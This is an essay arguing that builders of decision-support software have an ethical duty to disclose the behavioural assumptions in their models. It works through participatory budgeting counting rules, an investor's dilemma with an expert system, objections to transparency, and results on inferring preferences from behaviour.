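# Transparency about modelling assumptions as an ethical requirement for AI decision-support tools

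## Assumptions about people in decision-support tools

A decision-support tool is software that informs or recommends a choice which a person or public body then makes. Voting advice websites such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat compare a voter's answers to a policy questionnaire with the parties' answers and suggest a match. Hospitals use software that estimates a patient's risk, and ministries run economic models before they set a tax. In each case, the people deciding can ignore the advice. Regulators sometimes define narrower categories. ONC, the US federal office that oversees health-record software, has a separate category for "predictive" tools, which learn relationships from training data and use them to make a prediction or recommendation.

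A decision-support tool bases its advice on a model. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British civil service's guide to analysis, defines a model as "a tool used to study, or understand, a part of the real world". Models have to simplify. Winsberg and Harvard (2024), in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, compare them to subway maps. A subway map leaves out the distances between stations and the curves in the track, because passengers only need to know where to change lines. But a map that drew two nearby stations as a single dot would be a bad one, because passengers would try to change trains there. The test for a map or a model is whether it is good enough for its purpose, which often does not require it to be literally true.

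Simplifying people is not a serious flaw in a model, but users usually have no warning of the simplifications. Subway passengers, by contrast, can see at a glance that their map is not to scale. A behavioural assumption is a premise in a model about what people want, know or will do. It is implicit if it affects the model's output but the modeller has not stated it where users can find it.

*A Covenant with Transparency* (Fleischmann and Wallace, 2005), the article that proposed openness as a duty of model builders, lists four parties with a stake in the assumptions built into a decision-support tool: the modellers who build it, the clients who commission it, the users who work with it, and the people its decisions affect. One person can hold several of these positions. For example, a resident who consults voting software is both a user and an affected person. Others are affected without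 using the tool or having any dealings with the modeller, such as a resident who stays at home on voting day.

### Five kinds of behavioural assumption

The most obvious assumptions are about what people want. A navigation app that always offers the fastest route is built on the assumption that drivers want to save time, so it works badly for a driver who hates motorways.

Modellers must also decide whether to assume that people's preferences change. A streaming service that recommends films based on last year's viewing, for example, assumes that viewers' tastes have stayed the same. A model with fixed preferences assumes that people rank the options before the process begins and keep the same rankings throughout. The alternative is to model preference formation, the process by which people come to favour some options over others. Flanigan and Volić (2026) observe in their survey, *The New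 Mathematics of Democracy*, that classical voting theory typically takes preferences as fixed inputs, although campaigns, media and conversation shape them before anyone votes.

A third kind of assumption concerns what people know. A bus company that reroutes a service and forecasts the same number of passengers assumes that they have all heard about the change. Election simulations can also make assumptions about what voters know. Researchers simulated American elections with voters drawn from a large survey, assuming full turnout and complete ballots. Condorcet methods, which elect the candidate who beats every rival head to head, chose centrists more often than instant runoff, which eliminates the weakest candidate round by round. Flanigan and Volić recount that this difference largely disappeared once later simulations allowed for abstention, incomplete ballots and voters who misjudge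 where the candidates stand. Because several assumptions changed together, it is unclear from the comparison how much of the effect came from knowledge alone.

Modellers also make assumptions about how well people reason. A pension forecast may assume that 25-year-olds calculate what they will need at 70 and save accordingly. Finally, modellers make assumptions about whether people care about others. A council that expects households to sort their rubbish only under threat of a fine has assumed that they do not. Self-interest is particularly hard to test in voting, because a model that assumes selfish voters implies that a childless resident who votes for a playground wants to use it.

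The same behaviour often fits more than one of these assumptions. A household that stays on an expensive electricity tariff may like its supplier, may never have heard of the cheaper tariff, or may have heard of it but miscalculated the savings. The billing records would be identical in all three cases, but a tool built on the first assumption would recommend doing nothing, one built on the second would recommend a leaflet, and one built on the third would recommend an online calculator.

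### How participatory budgeting works

Participatory budgeting lets residents vote on which public projects to fund from a set budget. It began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989 and has spread to more than 7,000 jurisdictions, according to Flanigan and Volić. Typically, residents propose projects, a smaller group refines the list, and the wider population votes. It is a good running example because the counting rules are simple enough to work through by hand. It is also directly relevant, since *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (Adams, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2025) makes openness about assumptions the first ethical requirement for software that advises on such votes.

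The organisers have to choose a ballot format, which determines what voters can express, and an aggregation rule, which turns the ballots into a set of winning projects. On an approval ballot, voters tick the projects they support. A cumulative ballot gives each voter a fixed number of points to spread among the projects. *Participatory Budgeting with Cumulative Votes* (Skowron, Szufa and colleagues, 2020) defines it formally: each voter assigns every project a number of at least zero, and the numbers add up to one. When the Swiss city of Aarau held its first such vote in 2023, each resident had to spread ten points over at least three projects.

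The example below adapts one from *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, an online guide, but uses points instead of approval ballots. Suppose ten residents share a budget of €1,000 and have ten points each. Seven are keen on sport and three are parents of small children.

| Project | Cost | Points from each of the 7 sports fans | Points from each of the 3 parents | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
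| Cycle path | €700 | 6 | 0 | 42 |
| Outdoor gym | €300 | 4 | 0 | 28 |
| Playground | €180 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Children's library | €120 | 0 | 4 | 12 |

Most cities use the utilitarian greedy rule. In its usual form, officials go down the list in order of total points and fund each project that still fits the budget. Here they fund the cycle path and then the gym, which uses up the money. The parents, 30% of the voters, get nothing. Skowron and colleagues show the same problem in a case with 100 voters and a budget for ten equally expensive projects. Sixty voters spread their support evenly over one set of ten projects, and the other 40 do the same with a different ten. Greedy rules spend the whole budget on the majority's projects.

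The method of equal shares starts by dividing the budget equally among the voters, so each resident in the example controls €100. A project is affordable if its supporters have enough money left between them to pay for it. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, give the exact condition. Let bᵢ be the money voter i has left and uᵢ(p) the benefit that voter gets from project p. For each project, find the number α at which

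Σᵢ min(bᵢ, α · uᵢ(p)) = cost(p).

Each supporter pays α per unit of benefit, or whatever they have left if that is less. The rule funds the project with the lowest α, deducts the payments, and repeats until no project is affordable.

If benefit means points multiplied by cost, the affordable project with the most points, the cycle path, is funded first. Its seven supporters pay €100 each and have no money left, so nobody can pay for the gym. The three parents pay €60 each for the playground and their last €40 each for the library. The whole €1,000 is spent, and every resident has a winning project.

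The basic method rarely spends the whole of a real budget. In simulations with Polish ballots, Faliszewski and colleagues found that it spent on average only 32% of the money when they pooled all of a city's projects into one vote. Cities therefore add a completion step, for example by raising everyone's share and running the method again, then spending what remains by the greedy rule.

Pournaras (2025) reports in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that equal shares funded 17 of 33 projects in Aarau, where the greedy rule would have funded 7. This comparison applies both rules to the same ballots, which assumes that residents would have proposed and supported the same projects if they had expected a greedy count. That assumption may be wrong. Aarau's residents knew the counting method when they made their proposals, and Pournaras finds that the average proposal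 took up a 48.4% smaller share of the budget than is typical under the greedy rule. Residents who adapt their proposals to the rule would produce this pattern, although Aarau differs from other cities in more than its voting method.

### Where the assumptions enter

Now suppose the council buys software that reads the ballots, applies the greedy rule and recommends a list of projects for councillors to approve. The rule is meant to produce a high total benefit for residents, so the software needs a formula for benefit, which the ballots alone do not provide. Faliszewski and colleagues describe two. Under score utilities, a resident's benefit is the number of points they gave to the winning projects. Under cost utilities, the software multiplies the points for each winning project by its cost, on the assumption that expensive projects bring more value.

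The greedy rule funds projects in order of benefit per euro. With cost utilities, the cost cancels out and projects are ranked by total points, as above. With score utilities, they are ranked by points per euro. The playground and the library each have 10 points per €100, the gym has about 9.3, and the cycle path has 6. The software would recommend the playground, the library and the gym, at a total of €600, and the remaining €400 would not cover the cycle path. The cycle path drops out even though it has by far the most points and no resident has changed a ballot. Equal shares with score utilities gives the same list. Neither rule guarantees the highest total points. The cycle path, the playground and the library would also fit the budget, and together they have 72 points, compared with 58 for the recommended projects.

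Most cities rank by total points, which Faliszewski and colleagues suggest one could view as a "revealed preference" for the cost-based reading. The cities very likely had no such theory in mind and counted points because that is how votes are usually done. Assumptions become implicit in this way, when nobody recognises them as assumptions and so nobody writes them down.

The choice of data adds further assumptions. In Aarau, 1,703 of 14,310 eligible residents voted, about 12%. A modeller who uses those ballots to estimate what residents want must either assume that the other 88% resemble the voters or leave them out.

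Both formulas calculate benefit by adding up the value of each project separately, so they count a second playground next door to the first as worth just as much to a parent. Flanigan and Volić note more generally that using simple ballots implicitly assumes that people have simple preferences, and they describe ongoing work on models in which projects can substitute for or complement one another.

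Lastly, modellers may leave out parts of the decision process. Software that starts from a finished list of projects omits how somebody shortlisted them, and software that starts from the points residents give omits how residents formed their preferences. These omissions are harder to notice than a dubious formula because there is no formula to inspect.

### Open code, explanations and accuracy reports

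Publishing a tool's code does not necessarily disclose its modelling assumptions. Sampson, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in decision modelling*, a review of practice in health economics, support open code but warn that it is not enough for understanding a model. Code may need data that the modeller has not released, and complex code is hard to evaluate without documentation. They hold that only a full written description can convey the reasons behind a model's design. In the council's software, the crucial line would sort projects by total points, and a programmer could easily understand it without learning why benefit should rise with cost.

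Users can know a model's assumptions without reading its code. For *Ensuring Transparency in Computational Modeling*, Fleischmann and Wallace (2009) interviewed fourteen modellers at a corporate laboratory, some of whom thought that users needed a model's logic but not its technical details. The article does require modellers to know their own assumptions and communicate them clearly, and knowing them may well be harder than communicating them.

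Explaining a result is different from disclosing the assumptions behind it. If residents asked why the gym won, the council could answer that the gym had the second-highest total and fitted the remaining budget, which is a correct and complete account of the calculation. Aarau explained more than most cities. According to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), its website explained equal shares before the vote and afterwards showed how the money was divided between districts. Residents can understand explanations like these without learning what the count assumes about a project's value to them.

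Accuracy reports measure how closely a model's output matches some record. A high score over several quiet years is a poor guide to how well software will predict votes in a year when a campaign changes people's minds. For software that counts votes, accuracy means correct arithmetic. The Government Analysis Function distinguishes verification, which checks that an analysis is free of errors and meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits its purpose. The council's software could pass verification because the assumption is part of the specification.

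The council could therefore publish the code, explain every result and prove the arithmetic correct without residents learning that the software recommended the cycle path because of an assumption about how much expensive projects benefit them. Two sentences would be enough to tell them: "The software assumes that a resident's benefit from a project rises in proportion to its cost. If it counted only points as benefit, it would recommend the playground and the library instead of the cycle path."

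Two sentences take little time to write, but this example has only four projects and ten voters. A working model may contain hundreds of assumptions, many of which its builders have never noticed, and the client has to pay for the time it takes to write them down. Why should modellers still state their assumptions about people? What do users and affected people lose when they don't? Which methods for recording assumptions work?

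## Ethical arguments for stating assumptions, and objections to them

### Promises that a client can check

Richard Mason, a scholar of information systems, argued in 1994 that modellers make two promises to their clients and to society. The first, the covenant with reality, is that a model will be faithful to the world, and the second, the covenant with values, is that it will be faithful to what the client cares about. Budgeting software that lost a tenth of the ballots would break the first. Software that counted every ballot but favoured expensive projects, when the council wanted many cheap ones, would break the second.

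Fleischmann and Wallace, in *A Covenant with Transparency*, pointed out that people who cannot see into a model may have no way of telling whether the modeller has kept either promise. They proposed a third covenant to fill the gap. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Modellers owe clients a model that is faithful to reality and to the clients' values.
2. People should be able to check whether others have kept their promises to them.
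3. Clients can check a model's faithfulness only if they can see its assumptions.
4. Modellers should therefore make those assumptions visible.

The word "only" is doubtful, because clients can also judge a model by its results. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, describes the economist Andrea Prat's argument that investors do better to look at a fund manager's yearly returns than to ask for an explanation of the strategy. Managers who must explain themselves have an incentive to choose a strategy that looks appropriate to the investor, even when another would work better.

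Results are a good check on an assumption when they arrive soon and everyone agrees how to interpret them. For behavioural assumptions, results often meet neither condition. If the council builds the cycle path because its software assumed that benefit rises with cost, no later figure will show whether the assumption was right. The council could count cyclists, but it would need another assumption to compare the value of their rides with that of an afternoon at the playground. With tools like this one, the client therefore has to examine the assumption itself.

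A different weakness of the covenant with values is that the client's values may be bad. Diekmann (2011), in *Moral Mid-Level Principles in Modeling*, retells a claim by the statistician Stephen Fienberg about the 1990 US census, which undercounted minorities. According to Fienberg, a more accurate statistical method was available, but a few powerful people blocked it for political reasons. If that is true, a modeller who supplied the less accurate method served those people's values well. A duty of openness to the client alone would not have helped the people the census missed.

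### Rosemary's choice

Fleischmann and Wallace illustrate their covenant with a scenario from a 1994 workshop. Rosemary has managed pension accounts for ten years, with growing success, and now runs the pension fund of a large car company. A year ago her employer bought an expert system, a program that turns economic indicators into recommended investments. This week, all the indicators she has learned to trust point to a long fall in share prices, so she wants to sell. But the system recommends raising shares to 90% of the portfolio. She checks the figures she entered and gets the same answer. She doesn't know how the system produces its recommendations, and it may be malfunctioning.

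| | Share prices rise (the system was right) | Share prices fall (the system was wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Rosemary follows the system | The fund gains, but colleagues can dismiss her as someone who carries out the system's orders | The fund loses, pensions may shrink, and she looks incompetent for trusting a flawed model |
| Rosemary defies the system | The fund misses the rise and she may lose her job | She has protected the fund, but may get a name as a risk taker who was lucky this time |

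The claim that all four outcomes reflect badly on Rosemary seems too bleak, because few employers would hold a large gain against her. But the case doesn't depend on her reputation. Even if her job were safe, she would still have two conflicting judgements and no way to weigh them.

An investor needs to know a system's assumptions to judge how much its forecast should change her mind. Suppose her own evidence puts the chance of a market fall at 70%, and the system is right 80% of the time, using evidence independent of hers. If it forecasts a rise, she should lower her estimate of a fall to 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 37%, and she should probably buy. But suppose the system uses the same indicators as she does, and its forecast differs only because its designers assumed that investors always buy when prices drop. If she knows that investors have stopped doing so, the forecast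 gives her no new evidence and she should stay at 70%.

An accuracy report would give her the 80% figure, but it wouldn't show whether the system's evidence is independent of hers. To work that out, she needs to know the system's assumptions, and ten years of watching investors have prepared her well to judge them. A resident reading about voting software has no such experience, so the argument for stating assumptions is most persuasive when the users are professionals.

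### Who answers for the decision

The scenario also contains an argument from responsibility. People who must answer for a decision need to know its grounds. Rosemary must answer to the pensioners, who have no dealings with the modellers. If she relies on the system, its assumptions become part of her grounds, so the modellers have a duty to tell her what they are. Fleischmann and Wallace borrow a "reasonable person" standard for how much to disclose, which requires enough information for a reasonable person to make the decision.

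Diekmann describes a case where users lacked that information. Some mapping software divides a landscape into a grid and records the height of each square. Its designers assumed that a square lower than all its neighbours was an error, so the program raises its recorded height to match theirs. They also assumed that streams branch in a regular pattern. Many wetlands are small hollows that fill with water for part of the year and don't fit the pattern, so the software leaves them off the map. Planners who relied on such maps neglected or destroyed wetlands that had absorbed floods and sheltered rare species. A planner who knew about the correction could have sent someone to check the land. Assumptions about people can cause the same trouble.

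The designers of the Patriot missile-defence system assumed that crews would run it for short periods, and its timekeeping lost precision the longer it stayed on. According to Diekmann, it became useless after 20 hours. In the 1991 Gulf War, one battery had been running for 100 hours when it failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers.

One objection is that disclosure gives modellers an excuse. They could print "assumes short periods of operation" deep in a manual, then blame the crew for running the system too long. Fleischmann and Wallace say explicitly that a transparent modeller shares responsibility with the user, and users already carry most of it. In their article on public-health modelling, *Model-Based Policymaking*, Boden and McKendrick (2017) observe that inaccurate forecasts have rarely been punished and that university scientists are not personally liable for them.

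Modellers can fairly share some responsibility with users. Füchslin, Ambühl and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Aspects of Computational Modelling in Science, Decision Support and Communication*, hold that readers of a model's results have a responsibility to be aware of its limits, and that modellers must explain those limits in terms readers can understand. For this to be fair, it seems the user also needs time to consider the warning and the freedom to act on it. If Rosemary's employer sacks anyone who overrides the system, it is unfair to blame her for following it, even if she was told its assumptions. And a modeller who discloses a bad assumption is still responsible for choosing it, just as a landlord who mentions an unsafe balcony in the lease is still responsible for the balcony.

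### Informed decisions and the case for keeping quiet

Boden and McKendrick base their criteria for models that inform policy on the four principles of biomedical ethics: autonomy (the right to make informed decisions), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm) and justice (sharing benefits and burdens fairly). They split autonomy into two requirements, independence and transparency, since nobody can make an informed decision on partial or hidden information. They combine beneficence and non-maleficence into one criterion and leave justice unchanged.

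One argument for stating assumptions is that people have a right to make informed decisions. A recommendation can leave them misinformed if it depends on a premise they have never heard of and might reject, so modellers should tell them about such premises. According to Boden and McKendrick, policymakers rarely discover these premises themselves because modellers often report a single number, may play down uncertainty to protect the model's credibility, and lack a common language with policymakers. When a policy then fails, officials may blame social or economic conditions and never suspect the model.

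The medical analogy only partly fits policy, though, because a patient who hears about the risks of an operation can refuse it, while the public cannot refuse a decision made by a minister who has heard the assumptions. Residents cannot opt out of the council's budget, for example. Autonomy is therefore a good argument for openness in a voting advice website, where the person reading the advice also makes the choice. For the council's software, the argument covers only the councillors' freedom to decide, so openness for the sake of residents needs a different justification.

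Medicine also has a long history of experts who thought people were better off not knowing. Moore cites a 1961 survey in which about 90% of doctors said they would usually not tell a patient of a cancer diagnosis. The philosopher Stephen John has offered a much more careful argument for reticence in science. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), he denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be transparent, open, sincere or honest. As Moore explains the argument, lay people accept a scientific claim if they think it has met scientists' standards, and they infer this from how scientific institutions appear to work. But many people have a false picture of how good science works. When they see how it actually works, they may mistake normal practice for misconduct and reject a sound conclusion.

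John's main example is the leak of climate scientists' emails shortly before an international summit in 2009. In one, a scientist wrote of using a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline" in a series of temperature data. Moore agrees that the emails showed nothing like fraud, and that much of the scandal came from readers who didn't understand them. As a remedy, John considers "well-leading" speech, the benevolent opposite of misleading, in which experts guide people towards true beliefs, glossing over complications if necessary.

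Moore replies that this works only while nobody knows about it, since an expert cannot announce a policy of leaving out complications for the audience's own good. It also depends on an audience that already trusts the expert, and it backfires badly if exposed. Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's position as paternalistic. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) claims that people lose trust when they suspect that someone is withholding information for their own good. That is a psychological claim, and experiments on openness and trust have had mixed results.

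John shows that raw disclosure can mislead, but his argument is less of a threat to the duty to state behavioural assumptions. He denies a *basic* obligation, which leaves room for one that derives from something else, such as Rosemary's need for grounds. More importantly, the case for reticence depends on there being a sound scientific conclusion that the public ought to accept. Scientists have not established that a resident's benefit from a cycle path rises with its cost. Residents who learn that the software assumes this may well be right to trust it less. John's worry applies more strongly to assumptions that look odd but have good evidence behind them, such as the assumption that some people will ignore free money. In those cases, the modeller should give the evidence along with the assumption.

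In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen argues that openness changes how experts behave. Some will record reasons that are not their real ones. Others will use only reasons the public can follow, and so stop using the expertise that made them worth consulting, which Nguyen thinks is worse. For instance, a modeller might keep preferences fixed because a model of preference formation is harder to defend at a public meeting. This is a real drawback of requiring experts to *justify* every choice to laypeople. Modellers can reduce it by stating their assumptions and what difference these make, and by reserving the technical defence for readers trained to assess it.

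### Choices that the evidence does not settle

The arguments so far would apply even if every assumption were purely factual, but many are not. Harvard and Winsberg (2024), in *‘Managing values’ in health economics modelling*, use the term "value judgement" for a modelling decision that scientists agree has more than one legitimate option and that could have social or ethical consequences. Their examples come from LEAP, a simulation of asthma in Canada. One of its purposes is to estimate whether air filters are worth their cost over 16 years, which depends partly on how much wildfire smoke Canadians will breathe. Current climate models cannot adequately predict wildfires, so the modellers have to pick a range.

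Either error has a cost. If the modellers overstate future fires, governments may waste money on filters, or conclude that fires are beyond their control when better land management would help. If they understate them, people with asthma may go without protection. Whether people will keep their filters switched on would raise the same difficulty. The argument for disclosure is then:

1. Evidence leaves some modelling choices open.
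2. Those choices affect people who would weigh the possible errors differently.
3. Skill at modelling gives nobody special authority to weigh those errors for everyone else.
4. Modellers should therefore at least tell people which choices they made.

John (2019), in *Epistemic risk paternalism*, calls the problem behind this argument "epistemic risk misalignment", in which scientists settle such risks using values that their audience doesn't share. This problem fits awkwardly with the earlier defence of reticence, because an audience that doesn't know about the choice cannot discover the misalignment.

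Some philosophers doubt that stating assumptions would help. Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan had hoped that if scientists were explicit about their judgements, readers could "backtrack" to the point where they disagree and draw their own conclusions. Andrew Schroeder questions how many people have the time and skill to do that. Winsberg and Harvard are more pessimistic. They think transparency should at least let the public find out whether modellers' decisions conflict with the public's values, and that modelling will rarely meet this standard. In what they call the inarticulability thesis, they argue that modellers' many interlocking decisions come from a mixture of beliefs and values that modellers cannot put into words.

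The thesis seems plausible as a claim about motives, but much less plausible as a claim about assumptions. The programmer who wrote the council's software may not know why benefit should rise with cost, but anyone can state that the software treats benefit as rising with cost, and can run the alternative. A resident who sees the two resulting lists of projects can tell which one they prefer without knowing what the programmer was thinking.

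The number of assumptions is a more serious practical problem. Harvard and Winsberg write that many health-economic models involve hundreds or thousands of decisions. Nobody could list every assumption behind the council's software either, since it also depends on things such as residents having understood the ballot paper and next year's prices. A duty to state every assumption would be impossible to meet, and trying to meet it would make the important ones hard to find. The duty therefore has to be selective. Harvard and Winsberg suggest focusing on "pivotal" decisions, where the best choice is uncertain, the effect on results is large, or team members would favour different choices.

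Finding the pivotal assumptions takes work. Modellers can use sensitivity analysis, which means rerunning the model with different inputs or assumptions to see how much the output changes. Boden and McKendrick warn that the usual version varies numbers within the chosen model and does not show what a different model would have produced. For example, varying the points on the ballots would never reveal that the formula for benefit matters, because somebody has to think of another formula to find that out.

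### Other ways of handling value judgements

Harvard and Winsberg sort the alternatives to disclosure by whose values should guide a modeller's choices. One group of proposals leaves the choices with scientists. Heather Douglas holds that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough, but may not be a direct reason for accepting a claim. Daniel Steel would allow values to play a role only where the evidence does not identify a best option, and John has proposed fixed, high standards of evidence for public claims. Harvard and Winsberg find that such rules give too little guidance. For example, modellers could publish the same wide range of wildfire forecasts whether they were honestly reporting uncertainty or wanted filters to look like poor value in many scenarios.

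Helen Longino relies on criticism from a diverse scientific community, made in public venues and with the expectation that scientists will respond to it. Janet Kourany wants philosophers to help write ethical codes for research, and Matthew Brown asks scientists to come up with more options and identify who has a stake before they choose. These proposals are sensible, but powerful people can dominate a community's debate, and philosophers disagree with one another about ethics.

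Schroeder suggests that modellers find out which values the public holds, for example by survey, and base the headline result on them. Citizens would then seldom need to scrutinise a model, because its value judgements would already have a kind of legitimacy. Soazig Le Bihan objects that a divided public has no single set of values, and that the majority's values may be prejudiced. Wendy Parker proposes that scientists ask a study's users which errors they most want to avoid, and design the study accordingly. Harvard and Winsberg doubt that users could say in advance *how much* worse one error is than another.

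Harvard and Winsberg conclude that modelling teams should put some decisions to the whole team, including patients and members of the public, settle others in advance through published guidelines, and leave the rest to modellers who are open about what they chose.

Few of these alternatives could work without any disclosure. The critics in Longino's account need to know what the assumptions are before they can criticise them. If Schroeder surveyed the town about how the software should measure benefit, the questionnaire would have to state the assumption and its alternative. Fixed standards and ethical codes come closest to replacing disclosure, but someone still has to check that modellers have followed them. Disclosure alone is not enough, however, because a modeller can be open about an assumption that most residents reject, and somebody ought then to change it.

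### Citizens, vendors and secrets

Residents cannot opt out of the council's decision, but in a democracy they can contest it. This gives them a claim that Rosemary's pensioners may not have. Public decisions should be open to challenge by the people they bind. People cannot challenge an assumption they don't know about, so a public body should disclose the assumptions that shape its decisions.

The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* notes that governments often buy AI tools from private companies, which makes it even harder for the public to find out what their government is doing. If a council buys software that assumes residents' benefit rises with a project's cost, the councillors may not know that they have adopted this assumption, whereas someone could have objected if a councillor had proposed it in a meeting.

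Vendors may object that their methods are trade secrets. This is a reasonable objection to publishing code or training data, which a competitor could copy, but a poor one to publishing the sentence about benefit and cost, from which a competitor would gain almost nothing. The behavioural assumption may sometimes be the valuable idea itself. The vendor could then show it to an auditor in confidence, but the public body would still have to decide whether it can defend a decision whose grounds it is not allowed to reveal.

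The risk of gaming is a better reason for secrecy. If a tax office announced that its software assumes honest people don't claim more than a certain amount for travel, dishonest people would claim slightly less. The office should disclose details like that threshold only to an auditor. But people who adjust to a rule are not always cheating, and in participatory budgeting their response often serves the tool's purpose. If Aarau's residents proposed cheaper projects because they knew the counting rule, that effect is one of the attractions of equal shares. Whether to disclose an assumption should therefore depend on whether people's responses to it would defeat the tool's purpose.

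A deeper objection is that disclosure may change nothing. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the belief that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. Exposure achieves little if an organisation doesn't mind the publicity. An organisation can also hide a damaging fact by releasing it among thousands of trivial ones. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and organise a response. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people and institutions around the software as well as the software itself. *Transparent to whom* (2018) similarly concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience.

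These criticisms show that disclosure is not enough, but not that residents could manage without it. They also imply that residents must receive the information before the vote, while the council can still change the formula. A meeting or an official must have the power to change it, and somebody must be paying attention. Moore argues that laypeople rarely judge experts alone and mostly rely on "trust proxies", such as campaign groups, journalists, elected representatives or panels of randomly chosen citizens. AIDS activists played this role for patients when they challenged the way researchers ran clinical trials, and Moore thinks their criticism may have led to better science. A parents' association could do the same for the playground. Most residents would never need to read the software's documentation, provided that someone who shared their interests had done so.

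### Predicting people from their past

A further argument concerns tools that predict what people will do from what they or others have done before. Birhane (2022), in *Automating Ambiguity*, argues that such tools "create a world that resembles the past". The steps are these:

1. Predictive tools learn patterns from past behaviour.
2. Institutions act on the predictions, giving opportunities to some people and withholding them from others.
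3. Those actions affect what people can do next, and therefore what the next round of data contains.
4. The tools thus help to bring about the future that they predict, and people who did badly in the past continue to do badly.

Birhane's examples include a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned after finding that it discriminated against women. Its developers had trained it on ten years of applications, most of them from men. A more accurate tool might not have been fairer. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, notes that if past conditions have distributed merit unevenly, a procedure that sorts people accurately by merit will reproduce more of that unevenness than a more random one would.

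Predictions don't always tie people to their past. Birhane cites research on "performative prediction", meaning prediction that influences its own outcome, and some of the examples in that research are forecasts that make the predicted event less likely. A forecast of a traffic jam sends drivers down other roads and can prevent the jam. A forecast of crime can bring police who deter it. Predictions tie people to their past when the response makes the prediction more likely to come true, as when a bank refuses someone with a low score the loan that would have let them build a better record. Birhane also holds that people are unpredictable in principle, because a perfect model of a complex system would have to be as complex as the system. But decision-support tools don't need perfect models, and Birhane doesn't oppose all prediction.

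Suppose the council replaces the vote with software that uses earlier ballots to predict what each district wants. One district has had low turnout for years, so the software recommends few projects there. Its residents see nothing built and have even less reason to take part. The council could disclose that "the software assumes that districts want what they voted for in the past." This would have some value, because councillors who read it might spot the problem. But disclosure alone would not change the recommendations, which would still be based on votes in which most of the district's residents took no part.

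In this case the council needs a different design. It could ask residents again, reserve money for districts with low turnout, or try projects that nobody there has had the chance to support. Birhane and Cummins, in *Algorithmic Injustices* (2019), recommend starting from the people a system affects most and putting understanding ahead of prediction. For the council, that would mean finding out why people in the district don't vote before forecasting that they won't. Disclosure supports this redesign, since nobody can change a feedback loop they haven't noticed. Birhane also argues that modellers have to draw a boundary around the system, with no natural line to follow, and can never be certain that the factors outside it don't matter. The stated assumptions should include these omissions, such as the reasons for a district's low turnout.

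### A duty that survives the objections

Modellers cannot be expected to state every assumption to every audience, so a defensible duty has to be selective about both. It should cover any behavioural assumption for which a reasonable alternative would change the recommendation or who gains from it. Modellers can leave out the rest, but not having looked for such assumptions is no excuse for omitting them. The duty therefore includes a serious search, preferably with help from people outside the team. *Applying an ethical lens for more responsible modelling practice* (Szetey, Ward and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which modellers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, named assumptions embedded in data and models among their ethical concerns. Szetey and colleagues also found it useful to ask for whom a model was credible, legitimate and relevant.

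The client and the users need each important assumption explained in plain language before they rely on the tool, with enough detail to judge whether it holds in their case. People affected by the decision need a shorter statement while the decision is still open, and a named person or meeting to take objections to. An independent reviewer should have access to the full documentation, including material the vendor or the public body has good reason to keep confidential. The modeller has to write most of this. When a public body commissions the tool, it should make sure the statement reaches residents, since the modeller may never meet them.

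Readers need to know each assumption, the main alternative to it, how that alternative would change the recommendation, and why the modeller made the choice. "It is the usual method" is an acceptable reason if it is the true one. Modellers don't have to reconstruct their own motives or prove their case to every reader. Where a choice is too technical to explain, Harvard and Winsberg suggest that modellers be open about the difficulty.

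The council's two-sentence notice about benefit and cost includes the assumption, the alternative and the effect on the cycle path, but no reason for choosing the method. An honest reason might read: "We used this method because most cities do. We have not asked residents whether they agree with it."

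## What theory shows about models that treat behaviour as given

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no software can learn what residents want from what they do without making assumptions about them. A vendor therefore can't escape the duty by selling software that makes no assumptions. Other theorists have studied what happens when people react to a policy or a forecast, and how to choose for a group whose preferences keep changing.

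### Inferring preferences from choices

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. The reward function R gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner p is the decision rule that turns those values into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

An observer can see only the behaviour π. For every behaviour π and every reward function R, there is a planner p that produces π from R. The theorem holds because a planner can produce π whatever the person wants. Even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation is therefore compatible with any account of what they want.

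Suppose the council's website shows residents the playground and the library side by side, and 73% click on the playground. Software that infers preferences typically assumes "noisy rationality", meaning that people usually choose the better option and make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. In the standard formula, the gap in value between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities of being chosen, here ln(0.73/0.27), or about one unit. But residents may simply click on whatever is on the left. If the playground was on the left for 73% of them, the clicks are then no evidence that they prefer it. The council could test this by swapping the two options. If residents kept clicking on the left, most people would conclude that they were being careless. The clicks would fit equally well with a strong preference for whatever is on the left, but we reject that explanation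 because of what we already believe about people.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't settle which of the many possible explanations of a person's behaviour is right. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Two of the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour are that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, and that the person values doing exactly what they do at each moment. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation also gives one of about the same length, with the opposite preferences. For example, a parent who gives the playground six points may be voting for what she wants or for what she dreads.

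People choose between such explanations every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that they could not have learned these from observation alone. Software also needs such assumptions. They may be very good, but a modeller had to put them in and can therefore write them down.

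The simplicity result is weaker than the basic theorem. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also give evidence, but no proof, that sensible explanations are generally longer than the absurd ones.

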